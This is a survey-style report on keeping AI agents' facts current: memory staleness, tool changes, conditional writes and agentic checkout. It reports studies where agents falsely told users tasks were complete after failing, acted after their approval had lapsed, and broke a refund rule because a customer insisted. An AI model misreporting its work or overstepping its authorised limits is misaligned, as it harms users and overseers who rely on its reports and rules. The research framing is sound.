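| Who holds each licence | 1 day | 0 | 10 |
| Prices | 7 days | 4 | 20 |
| Contract terms | 30 days | 0 | 0 |

Without the schedule, errors rose from 4 to 45. The 4 errors made with the schedule all concerned prices, which changed too often for a weekly refresh. The contract terms were 29 days old in both versions, but this did not matter because they rarely changed. Singh and colleagues advise basing each interval on the measured rate at which the data changes, rather than on how important the data seems. They used invented data and one model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

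A schedule based only on the rate of change doesn't account for what the agent will do with the fact. Mansoor and colleagues built a system that goes further by estimating the chance that a stored web answer is outdated, using the formula above with a rate fitted to each type of question. It reuses the answer only if that chance is at most 10%. In a test on data stored for 24 hours, 3.3% of the results it reused came from pages that had changed, compared with 14.9% for a system with fixed expiry times, and it also avoided more searches than that system.

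The re-check rule accepts a chance of change of up to *c*/*L*, where *c* is the cost of a check and *L* is the cost of an error. A 10% limit therefore suits an error that costs ten times as much as a check, or $0.20 if a check costs $0.02. For the $90 booking, the limit should be about 0.02%. A cache designed for answering questions is far too permissive for an agent that spends money, even if it estimates the chance of a change accurately.

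Code can also wrongly treat policies as slow to change. Mansoor and colleagues put corporate and policy facts in a class where half of the pages change within 16 days. Their formula lets the system reuse an answer about the hotel limit for about 39 hours, even across midnight on 1 March.

Code is better than a model at comparing dates. In *ChronoState*, Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to make decisions such as whether stored data had expired or a deadline had passed. With timestamps in the prompt, it chose correctly 98.9% of the time, which would mean about 11 wrong decisions in every 1,000. The researchers still recommend ordinary code for simple expiry and deadline checks because it is more transparent and reliable. Code can get these comparisons right every time if its clock and stored dates are correct.

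But code covers only the facts that developers have listed. In Singh and colleagues' test, 109 of the 180 questions were about figures the developers had not registered, and the model had to write its own database queries. Most of the wrong answers unrelated to freshness came from these questions. For an agent that books or pays, a sensible default is to re-check any unlisted fact immediately before the commit step.

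A model is also better at working out what a plan depends on. Merimi and colleagues give the example of an assistant that chooses a restaurant at 1:05 p.m. for dinner at 8:30. At 6:40 an electricity company announces that a substation will be out of service that evening, leaving the restaurant's district without power. The notice does not mention the restaurant, and checking the restaurant's rating again would not reveal the problem.

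In one system, the model writes three to eight conditions when it makes a decision, each describing an event that would spoil the plan. Search software then compares new notices with these conditions and sends the model the best matches. In a test with 128 invented decisions, half of which needed to change, the software delivered 92% of the notices that mattered. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the right final choice 91% of the time, compared with 50% when it received no notices.

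Weaker models still made mistakes after receiving the news. Ministral 8B reached only 62%. Even when it received only relevant notices, it abandoned every plan in cases where the disruption would end before the plan began. In a separate test with 75 decisions, the researchers added a simple filter that discarded notices about disruptions starting after the activity had ended. Qwen3-235B's accuracy rose from 85% to 92%, while two stronger models did as well as before.

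These results suggest dividing the work as follows, although no study has tested the whole arrangement:

| Information | Work for code | Work for the model |
|---|---|---|
| Fare or room price | Read it again immediately before the commit step; for answers, use the interval from the formula | Choose among the options at the current price |
| Hotel limit or duty rate | Select the version by date and look for announcements | Draft an update for the policy's owner to approve |
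| Event in an old plan | Compare its date with today's and state the result | Ask the user what happened, if it matters |
| Disruption to a future plan | Match new notices to the stored conditions and compare the times | Write the conditions and revise the plan |
| Memory from earlier work | Look up the source record before the commit step | Identify memories that permit or forbid the action |

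## Retiring outdated memories and habits

An agent can safely keep a note of an old hotel limit in its memory as long as it looks up the current limit before every booking. If it ever skips the lookup, it may rely on the old note. Outdated notes are hard to retire because new information often comes without any reference to the notes it affects. An agent can also keep an outdated habit, such as an old way of calling a tool.

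### How a note outlives its fact

A language model carries nothing over from one task to the next. Software has to save something from one task and put it into the context of a later one. *When Does Memory Help?* compares five ways of doing this:

- **Full replay:** the software supplies the transcripts of all earlier sessions.
- **Retrieval:** it supplies only the stored records closest in meaning to the new request.
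- **Rolling summary:** a model rewrites a single summary after every session.
- **Fact store:** a model extracts facts, such as a customer's address, and a new value replaces the old one.
- **Hybrid:** the software combines a fact store with retrieval.

None of these designs links to the source of record. If an agent noted in February that hotels up to $250 are allowed and the limit then changes, the note stays the same until a later session mentions the new limit and the software matches it to the old note.

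The study tested the designs on simulated customer support, IT operations and personal assistance. In the hardest tasks, a user stated a value, changed it in a later session, and then asked the agent to act on it, for example by paying an agreed refund.

| Design | Tasks completed when a fact had changed | Cost per 1,000 simple tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Full replay | 100% | $1.26 |
| Rolling summary | 80–100% | $0.95 |
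| Fact store | 70–100% | $0.66 |
| Hybrid | 50–80% | $1.11 |
| Retrieval | 30–95% | $0.73 |

The ranges cover three models and three kinds of work, except for the hybrid. Its figures come from an earlier run with one model. Agents without memory completed almost none of these tasks. The costs are for simple customer-support tasks with GPT-4.1 mini.

Retrieval did worst because it returned the old and new values together, with no sign of which was newer. Even when the search found the latest value, agents ignored it in 45% of cases. The true share may be a little lower, because a person who checked 100 of the automatic labels disagreed with seven, and in all seven the agent had used the value. The hybrid did worse than the fact store alone because its retrieval half brought back values that the fact store had already replaced.

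The histories on which full replay looks ideal were only about five sessions long, and the amount of text to replay grows with every session. Even with full replay, Claude Opus 4.8, a strong model, completed only 75% of the customer-support tasks because it sometimes recalled the revised refund correctly but then asked for a supervisor's confirmation. Asking was arguably right, since the only evidence for the new amount was an earlier chat with the customer.

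The researchers also planted outdated records in the customer-support memories. When they corrupted 30% of the records, the hybrid's success rate fell by 25 percentage points. The fact store's fell by 20 points, although that result was statistically weaker. An earlier fact store, which extracted facts with fixed text patterns instead of a language model, lost at most 5 points because the patterns rejected many of the planted records, but people had to adjust the patterns by hand for each kind of work.

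### When the new fact doesn't mention the old one

A fact store can replace a refund amount when the user gives a new one. *STALE* tests a harder situation, in which the user mentions something that makes a memory invalid but doesn't correct the memory. In one example, a user says that they cycle to work, and months later says that they broke a leg playing basketball. The assistant should no longer plan a bike commute, even though the second message doesn't mention cycling. In other scenarios, both statements are about the same thing. For instance, a user who lives in Seattle later describes setting up utilities in a new apartment in Portland, without saying that they have moved.

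The researchers buried each pair of statements in up to 150,000 tokens of conversation. They then asked three separate questions about each of the 400 scenarios, for 1,200 in total:

- **Recognising the change:** does the user still cycle to work?
- **Resisting a false premise:** since the user cycles every day, can you write a bike maintenance plan?
- **Acting on the new fact:** can you suggest a commute for this week?

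The table shows the percentage of questions that each system handled correctly, averaged over the two types of scenario.

| System | Recognising the change | Resisting a false premise | Acting on the new fact | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81 | 22 | 63 | 55 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59 | 4 | 31 | 31 |
| GPT-4o mini | 20 | 0 | 6 | 9 |
| GPT-4o mini with LightMem | 37 | 1 | 16 | 18 |
| GPT-4o mini with CUPMEM | 90 | 77 | 38 | 68 |

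Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model without a memory system, recognised most of the changes when asked directly but failed to act on more than a third of them. It did much worse when questions were based on the old fact, as when an employee writes "find me another room under the $250 limit" after that limit has changed.

Records from LightMem, an existing memory system, show that it failed mainly when deciding whether to update old memories. It retrieved the new information for about 78% of the first two kinds of question. When saving that information, it had ranked the old memory among its top three candidates for an update in 60.5% of cases, but it had classified only 3.3% of those old memories as needing one. It therefore kept both versions, and the old one usually ranked first in later searches.

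CUPMEM, a prototype by the same researchers, resolves the conflict when it saves the new information:

1. A model extracts any change in the user's circumstances and files it under a fixed list of topics. The broken leg goes under health.
2. The software looks for older memories under that topic and under others that the change could affect, such as commuting. It also runs a small search across everything else.
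3. A model decides whether to keep each old memory, mark it as stale, replace it, or record that the current value is unknown.
4. When a question arrives, the software treats only active memories as current. It keeps stale ones as history and blocks plans that depend on them.

The "unknown" option matters because the injury rules out cycling but doesn't show how the user now gets to work. CUPMEM was much better at rejecting old assumptions than at planning around new facts, where it scored 38%. It ran on GPT-4o mini, so a stronger model might plan better.

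CUPMEM cost about $0.37 per scenario, compared with $0.02 for LightMem. CUPMEM's list of topics covers personal life, so a company would need to write its own. Each scenario contains only one change, but a real user's circumstances may change repeatedly.

### Why it isn't enough to add the correction

Keeping an old value next to its replacement can cause errors even when the agent has the information it needs to tell which is current. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave two models four numbered statements and told them that higher-numbered statements replaced lower-numbered ones. Both models answered all 74 questions correctly when given the current fact and three unrelated statements. When an outdated version of the fact took the place of one unrelated statement, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B.

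Part of that drop may come from the models' training, because the "current" facts were invented and the outdated ones often matched reality, such as that Beaumarchais wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) found a similar effect with real facts, such as which team a cyclist rides for. Two memory designs returned the same first result for every question, but one also returned old versions. Without dates, the old versions lowered answer accuracy by 30 percentage points for one model and 66 for another.

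Hu and Ramachandran (2026) found in *The Memory Trust Gap* that adding dates and sources helps. They tested four Qwen3 models of different sizes. In one set of tasks, the model had to choose a user's usual airline from three options, and its only information was an outdated note. All four models followed the note at least 92% of the time. A better model would not have solved the problem, because it would have had the same information.

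In the other tasks, the prompt also contained the current value from an authoritative source, such as a calendar showing that a meeting was in Room B. The next table shows how often the models acted on the current value for each of three ways of handling the old one.

| Model size (parameters) | Old and current values unmarked | Both marked with source and date | Old value removed |
|---|---|---|---|
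| 0.6 billion | 49% | 79% | 95% |
| 1.7 billion | 43% | 72% | 100% |
| 4 billion | 37% | 90% | 100% |
| 8 billion | 41% | 95% | 100% |

A wrong date can do more harm than no date. When the outdated note looked newer than the calendar entry, the largest model followed the note in every case in the most misleading version of the test, compared with 63% for the smallest. The larger models were easier to mislead because they read the dates correctly. Dating the note one day later than the current entry was enough.

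If an agent condenses its notes every night and stamps the result with that night's date, a limit it read in February will look as if it came from March. Ordinary software could make the same mistake. Each note should carry the date the agent read the source. The models tested are small by current standards, and their "calendar" was text in the prompt, so larger models using real tools may behave differently.

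### Habits with tools that have changed

Agents also remember how to do things. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Rot*, tested what happens when a tool changes after an agent has learned to use it. They built a calendar, a task list and a mail service, each in two versions that differed in one detail. For example, the calendar's field for participants was called "attendees" in one version and "guests" in the other.

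Two groups of agents completed a task successfully and then received a similar one. The service stayed the same for one group and changed without notice for the other. A third group had no earlier task. The changed service accepted requests in the old format but ignored the parts it didn't recognise, so an agent that still wrote "attendees" created an event with nobody invited.

The effect of experience depended partly on the documentation. In some tests the documentation was incomplete. For instance, it said that priority runs from 1 to 4 but not whether 1 or 4 is highest. In practice, some interfaces to the task app Todoist use 1 for the top priority and others use 4. With incomplete documentation, agents with current experience completed all their tasks, agents with no experience completed 63%, and agents with outdated experience completed 23%.

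Even with complete documentation, agents with outdated experience succeeded in 26% to 49% of tasks, depending on the type of change, while inexperienced agents succeeded in 88% to 100%. The 49% comes from cases where the tool's description, already in the context, listed the new field. In 347 of 348 failed runs, the agent told the user that the task was done. The mail change, which altered who received a reply by default, was the exception. It caused no failures because the agents always specified the recipients.

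The agents failed because they had stopped checking the documentation. At most 6% of experienced agents searched it before making a change. More practice lowered success from 46% after one earlier task to 26% after ten. Outdated experience did less damage as written notes than as a full conversation. In tasks that required the agent to remember something, it lowered success by 53 percentage points when it was in the conversation, 27 when it was in a memory file and 20 when the software retrieved only the most relevant notes. Saving the outdated procedure as a reusable script lowered success by 30 points.

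Xu and colleagues then tried several additions to the second task, all with outdated experience in the conversation:

| Addition | Success with complete documentation | Success with incomplete documentation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 23% |
| Version number and notice of an update | 50% | Not tested |
| Standing instruction to read the documentation first | 29% | Not tested |
| The same instruction next to the user's request | 99% | 25% |
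| Instruction to check the saved result and correct it | 91% | 69% |

Checking the result was the only addition that helped much when the documentation was incomplete. It took 6.5 to 10.6 model calls per task, compared with about 3 for an agent whose experience was current. The check also happens after the agent has made the change, which is fine for a calendar event but may be too late for a non-refundable room booking.

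It may take less effort to save the check as part of the habit. When a hand-written task that ended by checking the result replaced the agents' earlier one, 84% of agents copied the check and 88% succeeded. Nobody has yet shown that this works with notes or scripts that agents write for themselves.

Agents recover more easily when a change produces a visible error. In *ScrambleToolBench*, Toh, Majumder and colleagues (2026) gave agents a simulated computer with 28 commands under meaningless names such as "fn_efc8", and the agents learned what each command did by trying it. Each session had five tasks, and between tasks the software reassigned seven of the names. The researchers counted how often agents called a name that no longer ran the command they had learned. Some agents also had a memory of commands and procedures that they could update.

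| Model | Outdated calls per task, without and with memory | Sessions completed, without and with memory |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 3.67 → 2.05 | 25% → 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.75 → 2.77 | 90% → 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.38 → 2.76 | 35% → 60% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.93 → 0.44 | 90% → 95% |

An agent may need one outdated call to discover that a name has changed, but some agents made many more. In one session, Qwen kept calling a command that had stopped finding files, each time with a slightly different search term. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made more outdated calls with memory than without it but still completed more sessions, so its correct memories helped more than the outdated ones hurt. The commands only looked up information, so mistakes did little harm. With tools that make payments or delete data, a single outdated call could do more harm than the memory does good.

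### Expiry, links, overwriting and deletion

An expiry date works well when somebody knows in advance when a fact will stop being true. A note about the Section 122 duty could have included the duty's end date, 24 July, from the start. Usually nobody knows, so the developer has to choose how long notes last. If they last 30 days, a note written on 20 February would keep the $250 hotel limit in use until 22 March, three weeks too long. The agent would also lose notes that were still correct and have to relearn them.

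*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes letting memories gradually lose relevance the longer an agent goes without retrieving them. This seems risky for company rules, because an agent that books hotels every day would keep retrieving an outdated spending limit, which would stop it from expiring. In a test of updated facts in *TEPA* (2026), a memory that kept only recent entries scored 58%, the same as one that kept everything. A memory that replaced each value with the latest scored 89%.

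**A link to the source** lets the agent read the current value before it acts. This takes one lookup per use, and it fails if the agent doesn't follow the link. Nakayashiki's agents, which were allowed two lookups, usually used them on the wrong memories. It is safer for the software to follow the link itself. When Xu and colleagues put the current documentation next to a memory file, the loss from outdated experience fell from 27 percentage points to 10. Labelling the file with the service's version reduced the loss only to 20.

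**Overwriting** did well in several of these studies, but the software has to recognise that two statements concern the same fact. In Murshed's tests, a system that matched exact names returned the current fact first for 97% of questions when every statement used a person's or team's full name, but for only 17% when later statements used short forms, such as a surname alone. Looser matching raised the 17% to 71%, and a list of alternative names raised it to 78%. A company's memory has the same problem if one note mentions a "hotel limit" and another a "lodging cap".

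Overwriting an old value also destroys the history that an auditor needs, and if the new value is wrong, the correct one is lost. *StateFuse* (2026) found it safer to keep conflicting records visible and let the agent decline to answer than to settle on one value before checking it. Instead of overwriting the old value, software can keep it and mark it as invalid, but this works only if searches take the mark into account. Murshed found that Graphiti, a widely available memory system, marked old facts as invalid but ignored the marks in its default search.

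**Deletion** takes little effort and removes the old value from the agent's view completely, but it can remove too much or too little. In one of Murshed's tests, a smaller model updating an outdated entry also changed a neighbouring fact. Copies of the old value can also remain elsewhere. In Xu and colleagues' tests, 60% to 73% of the memory files recorded the old way of calling a tool, as did 92% of the notes that agents saved with scripts. Deleting the original conversation would leave all of these in place. *When Should LLM Agents Forget?* (2026) recommends making deletions reversible where possible, so old notes should be archived, as old policies are.

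No study has compared all four remedies on the same tasks, and very few have tested them on actions that cost money. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) points out that *STALE* doesn't test whether an agent refrains from a tool call based on an outdated value, and that tests of deletion don't check whether anyone reversed the effects of the deleted information.

A developer can avoid most of these difficulties with a hotel limit by never storing the number. The agent's note can instead read "look up the limit in the travel policy before booking", which stays correct when the limit changes. Memory is more useful for facts recorded nowhere else, such as an employee's usual airline. The agent can show the employee the remembered airline and ask them to confirm it before paying.

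## Making a booking, payment or update fail if something has changed

A fare that an agent reads at 10:00 can change before the agent books at 10:05. Checking again at 10:04 reduces the risk, but the fare can still change in the last minute. Only the system that receives the booking can prevent this, by comparing the fare the agent read with the current fare at the moment it records the booking, and rejecting the booking if they differ.

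### How much a last-minute check helps

Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, which is unrelated to the Amazon paper with the same short title, studied 66 everyday tasks in banking, travel, messaging and office work. In 56 of them, a later step relied on something that an earlier step had read, such as a calendar entry. They tried three remedies with an agent running on GPT-4o:

- **Rewriting the request** to discourage plans that check first and act later. The number of plans with such a gap fell from 55 to 53.
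- **Monitoring the tool calls** for risky pairs. The software detected 25% of the risky sequences in the benchmark's model solutions and 14% in the agent's own plans.
- **Combining two calls into one tool**, so that the model doesn't stop to think between them. In the messaging tasks, the average gap fell from 1.7 seconds to 0.07.

Together, the remedies cut the share of affected runs from 12% to 8%. With 66 tasks, that is a drop from about eight runs to five, which could be due to chance. The shorter gap, which came from changing the tools, is a more convincing result.

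Later work on agents that operate a web browser supports this. In one test in *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), agents had to buy a ticket only if it cost $600 or less. The price rose from $500 to $700 while the model was deciding, and all ten agents tested failed. The researchers then gave one agent software that recorded changes to the page and cancelled the click if it found any. That agent had failed in all 14 test cases without the software, but made no such error in ten attempts at each case with it. A warning in the prompt about page updates made no measurable difference.

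The software left a gap of about 0.13 seconds, compared with around 10 seconds of thinking time. How much this gap matters depends on when changes happen. When Zheng and colleagues deliberately changed a database between the check and the write, 45.5% of writes were unsafe with or without a separate check. When changes came at random times, at most 0.2% of writes were unsafe with the check, compared with 66% without it in one of the busiest settings. Their database ran locally and responded in under a millisecond. A booking sent over the internet takes longer, so more changes would happen between the check and the booking.

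### A conditional write, step by step

With a conditional write, the receiving system accepts a change only if the record is still at the version the agent read. HTTP, the protocol that browsers and most online services use, has a standard way to do this. The server labels each version of a record with an "ETag", and a program sends that label back in an "If-Match" header when it tries to change the record.

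Suppose a company's travel system holds a record of an employee's stay in Denver from 10 to 13 March. The employee asks the agent to add a night. While the agent is working, a manager moves the trip back by a week.

1. **Read version 7.** The agent's software fetches the record, which gives the dates as 10 to 13 March and has the ETag "7".
2. **Decide.** The model proposes a new checkout date of 14 March.
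3. **Send the update with a condition.** The software adds If-Match: "7", which means "only if this is still version 7".
4. **Get a refusal.** The manager's change has made the record version 8. The server changes nothing and returns the code 412, "Precondition Failed".
5. **Read again.** The record now says 17 to 20 March.
6. **Decide again.** The model can propose a checkout date of 21 March, or ask the employee whether the extra night is still needed.
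7. **Send the new update** with If-Match: "8".

Without the condition, the agent would have saved 10 to 14 March and erased the manager's change. The server must compare the labels and save the record as a single operation. Otherwise, it could overwrite a change made between the two steps.

An ETag can be any string, so the software should send it back exactly as received. Some servers issue "weak" ETags, which begin with W/ and can't satisfy If-Match. Other servers ignore If-Match. A developer can check for this by updating a test record with an old ETag and confirming that the server rejects the update. Zheng and colleagues list similar features in other systems, including condition expressions in Amazon's DynamoDB database.

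The software should keep the version number itself. When Zheng and colleagues relied on the number the model wrote in its request, 4.9% of decisions led to an unsafe write. In 44% of its requests, one small model, Phi-4-mini, wrote a different number from the one it had been given, and a wrong number sometimes matched the new version by chance. When the software supplied the number it had recorded, there were no unsafe writes.

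A careless retry can also defeat the check. If the agent resends its old update with the new version number, the server will accept it. Zheng and colleagues measured how often small models tried to repeat an action after a refusal, in cases where no repetition was safe:

| What the refusal told the model | Tried again |
|---|---|
| The version has changed, with a possibly outdated copy of the record | 48.2% |
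| The version has changed, with the current record | 26.6% |
| A required condition failed, with the current record | 5.2% |
| Which condition failed, and its current value | 1.6% |

A good refusal explains what changed. When the system in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) refuses an agent's edit to a shared file, it returns the current file, the differences since the agent last read it, and a list of other files the agent has read that have since changed. It also briefly reserves the file for that agent, so that two agents don't keep invalidating each other's work.

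### When a change doesn't matter

A version check rejects an update after any change to the record, even a corrected spelling. In the database tests, it blocked 80% of the harmless changes. Sending the conditions that the action depends on instead, such as "only if this order has not been refunded", blocked none of them.

*From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes an £80 refund for a defective product. The agent has a refund limit of £100 and waits for approval. Each change below would alter a version number, but only some should stop the refund.

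| Change during the wait | What should happen |
|---|---|
| The customer's display name changes | Update the name and pay |
| The limit falls to £90 | Pay |
| The limit falls to £50 | Block the payment |
| A correction shows that the product had no defect | Reconsider the case |
| Another worker issues the refund | Block the payment |

Their software stores the conditions for each pending action and rechecks those that a change could affect. It gave the intended response in all 210,000 simulated runs, but these repeated only 15 cases. Developers wrote the conditions, and the runs didn't involve a language model. The results don't show that developers can list every condition that matters in real work.

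Missing conditions are the main weakness of this approach. Zheng and colleagues tested five dangers that their conditions didn't cover, such as an expired approval, and the conditions missed all five. A version check caught three because the record itself had changed. For a costly action that is hard to undo, using the version check makes sense despite some needless refusals.

Both kinds of check can miss information held in another system. A hotel's system can refuse a booking if the room price has changed, but it can't check the company's spending limit. If finance lowers the limit from $250 to $200 just after the agent's last check, the hotel will still accept a $240 booking.

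One remedy is a short-lived permission, which Santos-Grueiro (2026) tested in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*. The approval service issues a permission for one exact action, and the service that carries out the action uses up the permission as it makes the change. Finance's system could issue one for a particular $190 room, valid for two minutes. The permission stays valid until it expires, even if finance changes its mind, so the period should be short. The service that makes the booking must also be able to check the permission, which the company's own booking software can do but an outside hotel's system probably can't.

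### Agents that share records

Databases can also prevent conflicts by locking a record so that nobody else can change it. This works well when a transaction takes milliseconds, but an agent may think for minutes while everyone else has to wait. Starting again after a conflict is also wasteful, because the agent may lose minutes of work.

*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods on ten tasks in which several agents changed the same records. Without coordination, 13% of runs succeeded. With locks, the work was only 1.04 times as fast as running the agents one after another. Starting again after each conflict was slower than running them in turn and used 1.83 times as many tokens. The paper's own method tells an agent what has changed and lets it repair the affected steps. This was 1.4 times as fast as running the agents in turn, and its success rate was within 5%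 of theirs.

That method depends on being able to undo actions that happened in the wrong order, so it doesn't suit non-refundable purchases. *REVISE* (2026) describes a safer method for these purchases, in which the software holds back an agent's actions until it has checked them against every later revision.

An agent can also pass on outdated information without changing anything. In *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026), one agent read a support ticket and handed its decision to another, and then the ticket changed. The database didn't check what the first agent had read because that agent had written nothing. If one agent compares fares and another books, the first should hand over the offer's identifier and version along with its recommendation.

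### Systems that offer no such check

Many systems accept any valid update, whatever the agent last read. A developer still has several options:

- **Send all of the company's changes through one program** that compares versions before it writes. This doesn't protect against people who edit the record directly.
- **Put the last reading, the comparison and the write in a single tool**, so that the model doesn't think between them.
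- **Start with a step that is easy to undo**, such as a free hold, a refundable fare or a draft form.
- **Read the record back afterwards** and correct it if necessary, provided that the action can be undone.

If the action is costly and none of these is possible, the agent should prepare everything and leave the last click to a person. The price can still change while the person decides, but they will see the total on the final page.

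### From a quote to a payment

A purchase needs a different kind of protection because the buyer isn't editing the seller's record. The buyer wants to pay only if the price, stock and terms are still acceptable. A quote gives the strongest protection because the seller promises to honour the price until a stated time. If the goods are sold without a quote, the agent has to rely on the seller's checkout.

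Two published protocols describe how an agent and a seller can run a checkout. The first, described on Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* page, is an open standard created by Stripe, OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI's *Agentic Checkout Spec* documents that standard's September 2025 version. OpenAI has since scaled back checkout inside ChatGPT, but the standard is still developing, and Stripe links to a version dated 17 April 2026. The second is the Universal Commerce Protocol. Shopify's *Checkout MCP* documentation shows how shops on its platform use it.

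In both, a purchase goes through a checkout session, which is the seller's record of one planned order:

1. **Create the session.** The agent sends the items and, if it has one, the delivery address.
2. **Get the seller's total.** The seller works out prices, shipping and tax, and does so again whenever the order changes. In one of Shopify's examples, two sweaters at $89 each come to $197.66 with shipping and tax. A spending limit should therefore apply to the total, not the listed price.
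3. **Compare the total with the limit.** The agent's software does this just before payment.
4. **Check price and stock one last time.** The seller can do this before taking payment.
5. **Pay and confirm.** The agent sends the payment details and then makes sure that an order exists.

The fourth step may not happen. In the version that the payment company Adyen describes in *Agentic Cart API integration* (2025), sellers can ask Adyen to contact their server for a final price or stock check before it charges the card, but this is off by default. Adyen charges the total that the seller supplies. The seller's check can catch a sold-out item, but it doesn't compare the total with the buyer's limit.

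The fifth step also has a gap. In both sets of documentation, the final request contains payment details but no field for the total the buyer expects, so the agent can't use it to buy only if the total is still $412. A single-use payment card or token with a spending limit offers some protection, since the payment should fail if the total exceeds the limit, but any increase within the limit would still go through.

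Shopify's sessions have an expiry time, but this doesn't guarantee the price until then. A developer should check the seller's terms for a price guarantee. Each update to a session replaces the whole checkout, and Shopify's update tool has no field for an expected version. If the buyer adds an item on the shop's website and the agent then sends an update based on its old copy, the new item disappears. The agent should therefore fetch the session again before every update.

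### A fare that rises from $412 to $455

An employee asks an agent to book a flight for up to $430. At 10:00 the airline offers a refundable ticket for $412 and promises to hold that price until 10:20. The agent asks the employee to confirm the flight times.

If the employee answers at 10:05, the agent should book with the original offer, even if the airline's website now shows $455. The airline has agreed to sell at $412, and a new search could replace that offer with one that costs $43 more.

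If the employee answers at 10:25, the offer has expired. The agent requests a new offer, and the price is now $455. The employee has confirmed the flight but has not agreed to spend more than $430, so the software should block the payment. The agent can then write: "The fare has gone up from $412 to $455, which is $25 over your limit. I can hold this price until 10:45. Shall I book it or look for another flight?"

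If the employee agrees, the software should raise the limit to $455, only for this flight and only until 10:45. Removing the limit would leave no protection if the fare rose again. If the $430 limit is a company rule, the employee may not have the authority to waive it, in which case someone who does should decide.

The table covers the other likely outcomes.

| What the agent finds before paying | What it should do |
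|---|---|
| $412 on the same terms | Proceed |
| $425 on the same terms | Proceed if the instruction was "up to $430"; ask if it was "book the $412 fare" |
| $455 | Ask, and stop if nobody answers |
| $412, but no longer refundable | Ask |
| The payment request gets no reply | Look for the booking before doing anything else |
| The airline doesn't allow agents to book | Stop and give the employee the flight details |

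### Errors that a price check can miss

**Retrying a payment can create a duplicate booking.** Suppose the agent sends its payment at 10:05 and the connection drops. The airline may have issued the ticket, or it may never have received the request. If the agent sends the request again, the employee could end up with two tickets for $824.

An idempotency key prevents a retried purchase from going through twice. The software attaches this unique code to the purchase and sends it again with every retry, so that the seller can recognise the repeat and return the first result. OpenAI sends a key with every request, and Shopify requires one to complete or cancel a checkout. The software should create and save the key before the first attempt, because if the model generates a new key for each retry, the seller will treat the retries as separate purchases.

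An idempotency key only identifies repeats of the same request. If the employee has meanwhile booked the flight by phone, the agent's key won't match that booking. Zheng and colleagues saw this kind of failure when a duplicate check looked only for the agent's own marker. Before paying, the agent should also look for an existing booking for the same traveller and trip.

**A check may read a cache.** A fare-search service that stores results for 15 minutes can return $412 at 10:05 without contacting the airline, so the agent only rereads the old price. In the database tests, a check that read permissions from a cache allowed actions whose permission had been withdrawn. The final check should therefore go to the system that will sell the ticket. A conditional write is safer because a cached record comes with an old ETag, so the server refuses the update. The agent must then bypass the cache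 when it rereads the record, or the server will keep refusing.

A ticket can stop being refundable while its fare stays at $412. Santos-Grueiro describes a similar problem with software releases, where a version check succeeded because the files were unchanged, even though the owner had withdrawn permission to publish them. For a flight, the software should compare everything the choice depended on, such as the dates, baggage allowance and refund terms. If the airline guarantees that an offer identifier covers all of these, booking by that identifier is simpler.

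### Sellers that shut agents out

An agent's permission to use a seller's site can also change. On 11 November 2026, United Airlines said it was banning AI agents from booking flights for travellers. It cited security risks and possible breaches of federal rules, according to CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers* (2026). According to a summary on Slashdot, the ban applies to "unauthorized third-party" agents and also covers check-in and account changes.

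Cross (2026), in *AI Booking Agents Banned by United Airlines*, reports that United changed its contract of carriage that day and may cancel any reservation made in breach of it. United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, has also given a commercial reason, that the airline doesn't want a new intermediary between itself and its customers. Schlappig (2026), in *United Airlines Bans "AI Agents," Claims It's To "Protect Customers"*, says the wording is broad enough that it might affect tools that search for flights bookable with miles.

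The effective date is less clear. EconoTimes' *United Plans New Limits on AI Agents Using Its Travel Services* (2026) says United didn't say when the changes would apply, but Cross describes the contract as already updated. A developer should assume the ban is in force.

An agent relying on an October note that United accepts its bookings would now be acting on a superseded rule. The booking could pass every check on price and seat availability, and the airline could still cancel it later, when a replacement may cost much more. The software should keep a dated list of sellers whose terms allow agents, and treat a ban as a reason to stop. The agent should not pose as a person to get around the ban, but it can still give the employee the flight number and fare so they can book the flight themselves.

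### Rules in code and instructions to the model

A developer could tell the model to check the price and never exceed $430, or write software that blocks the payment. Santos-Grueiro's experiments help show how well instructions work. The prompt allowed agents to make a change only while its approval and the conditions behind that approval still held. Partway through each task, the approval or one of the conditions changed. The table shows how often agents went ahead without valid authority.

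| Model | No notice | Status tool available | Told about the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 2 of 36 | 1 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 22 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 17 of 27 | 0 of 23 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 32 of 36 | 10 of 36 |

Fable has fewer runs because its provider refused some of the tasks. The numbers in the first column are partly unavoidable, since in 22 of the 36 runs the agent had no way to discover the change. In the other 14 it could have found out by reading again, but GPT went ahead in 8 and Sonnet in 9. The strongest models nearly always followed the rule once they knew about the change, but they differed in how often they checked for one. GPT used the status tool after the change in 34 of 36 runs, and Sonnet in only 12.

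Models can also break a rule that hasn't changed. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested agents in simulated airline and retail customer service. In one case, the prompt required refunds to go to the original payment method or a gift card, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to send one to a PayPal account because the customer insisted. The researchers then added software that checked each tool call against formal rules and made the model try again if the call broke one. Compliance rose from 77.4% to 100% for Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. Both models' task completion rates also rose by about 3 to 5 percentage points.

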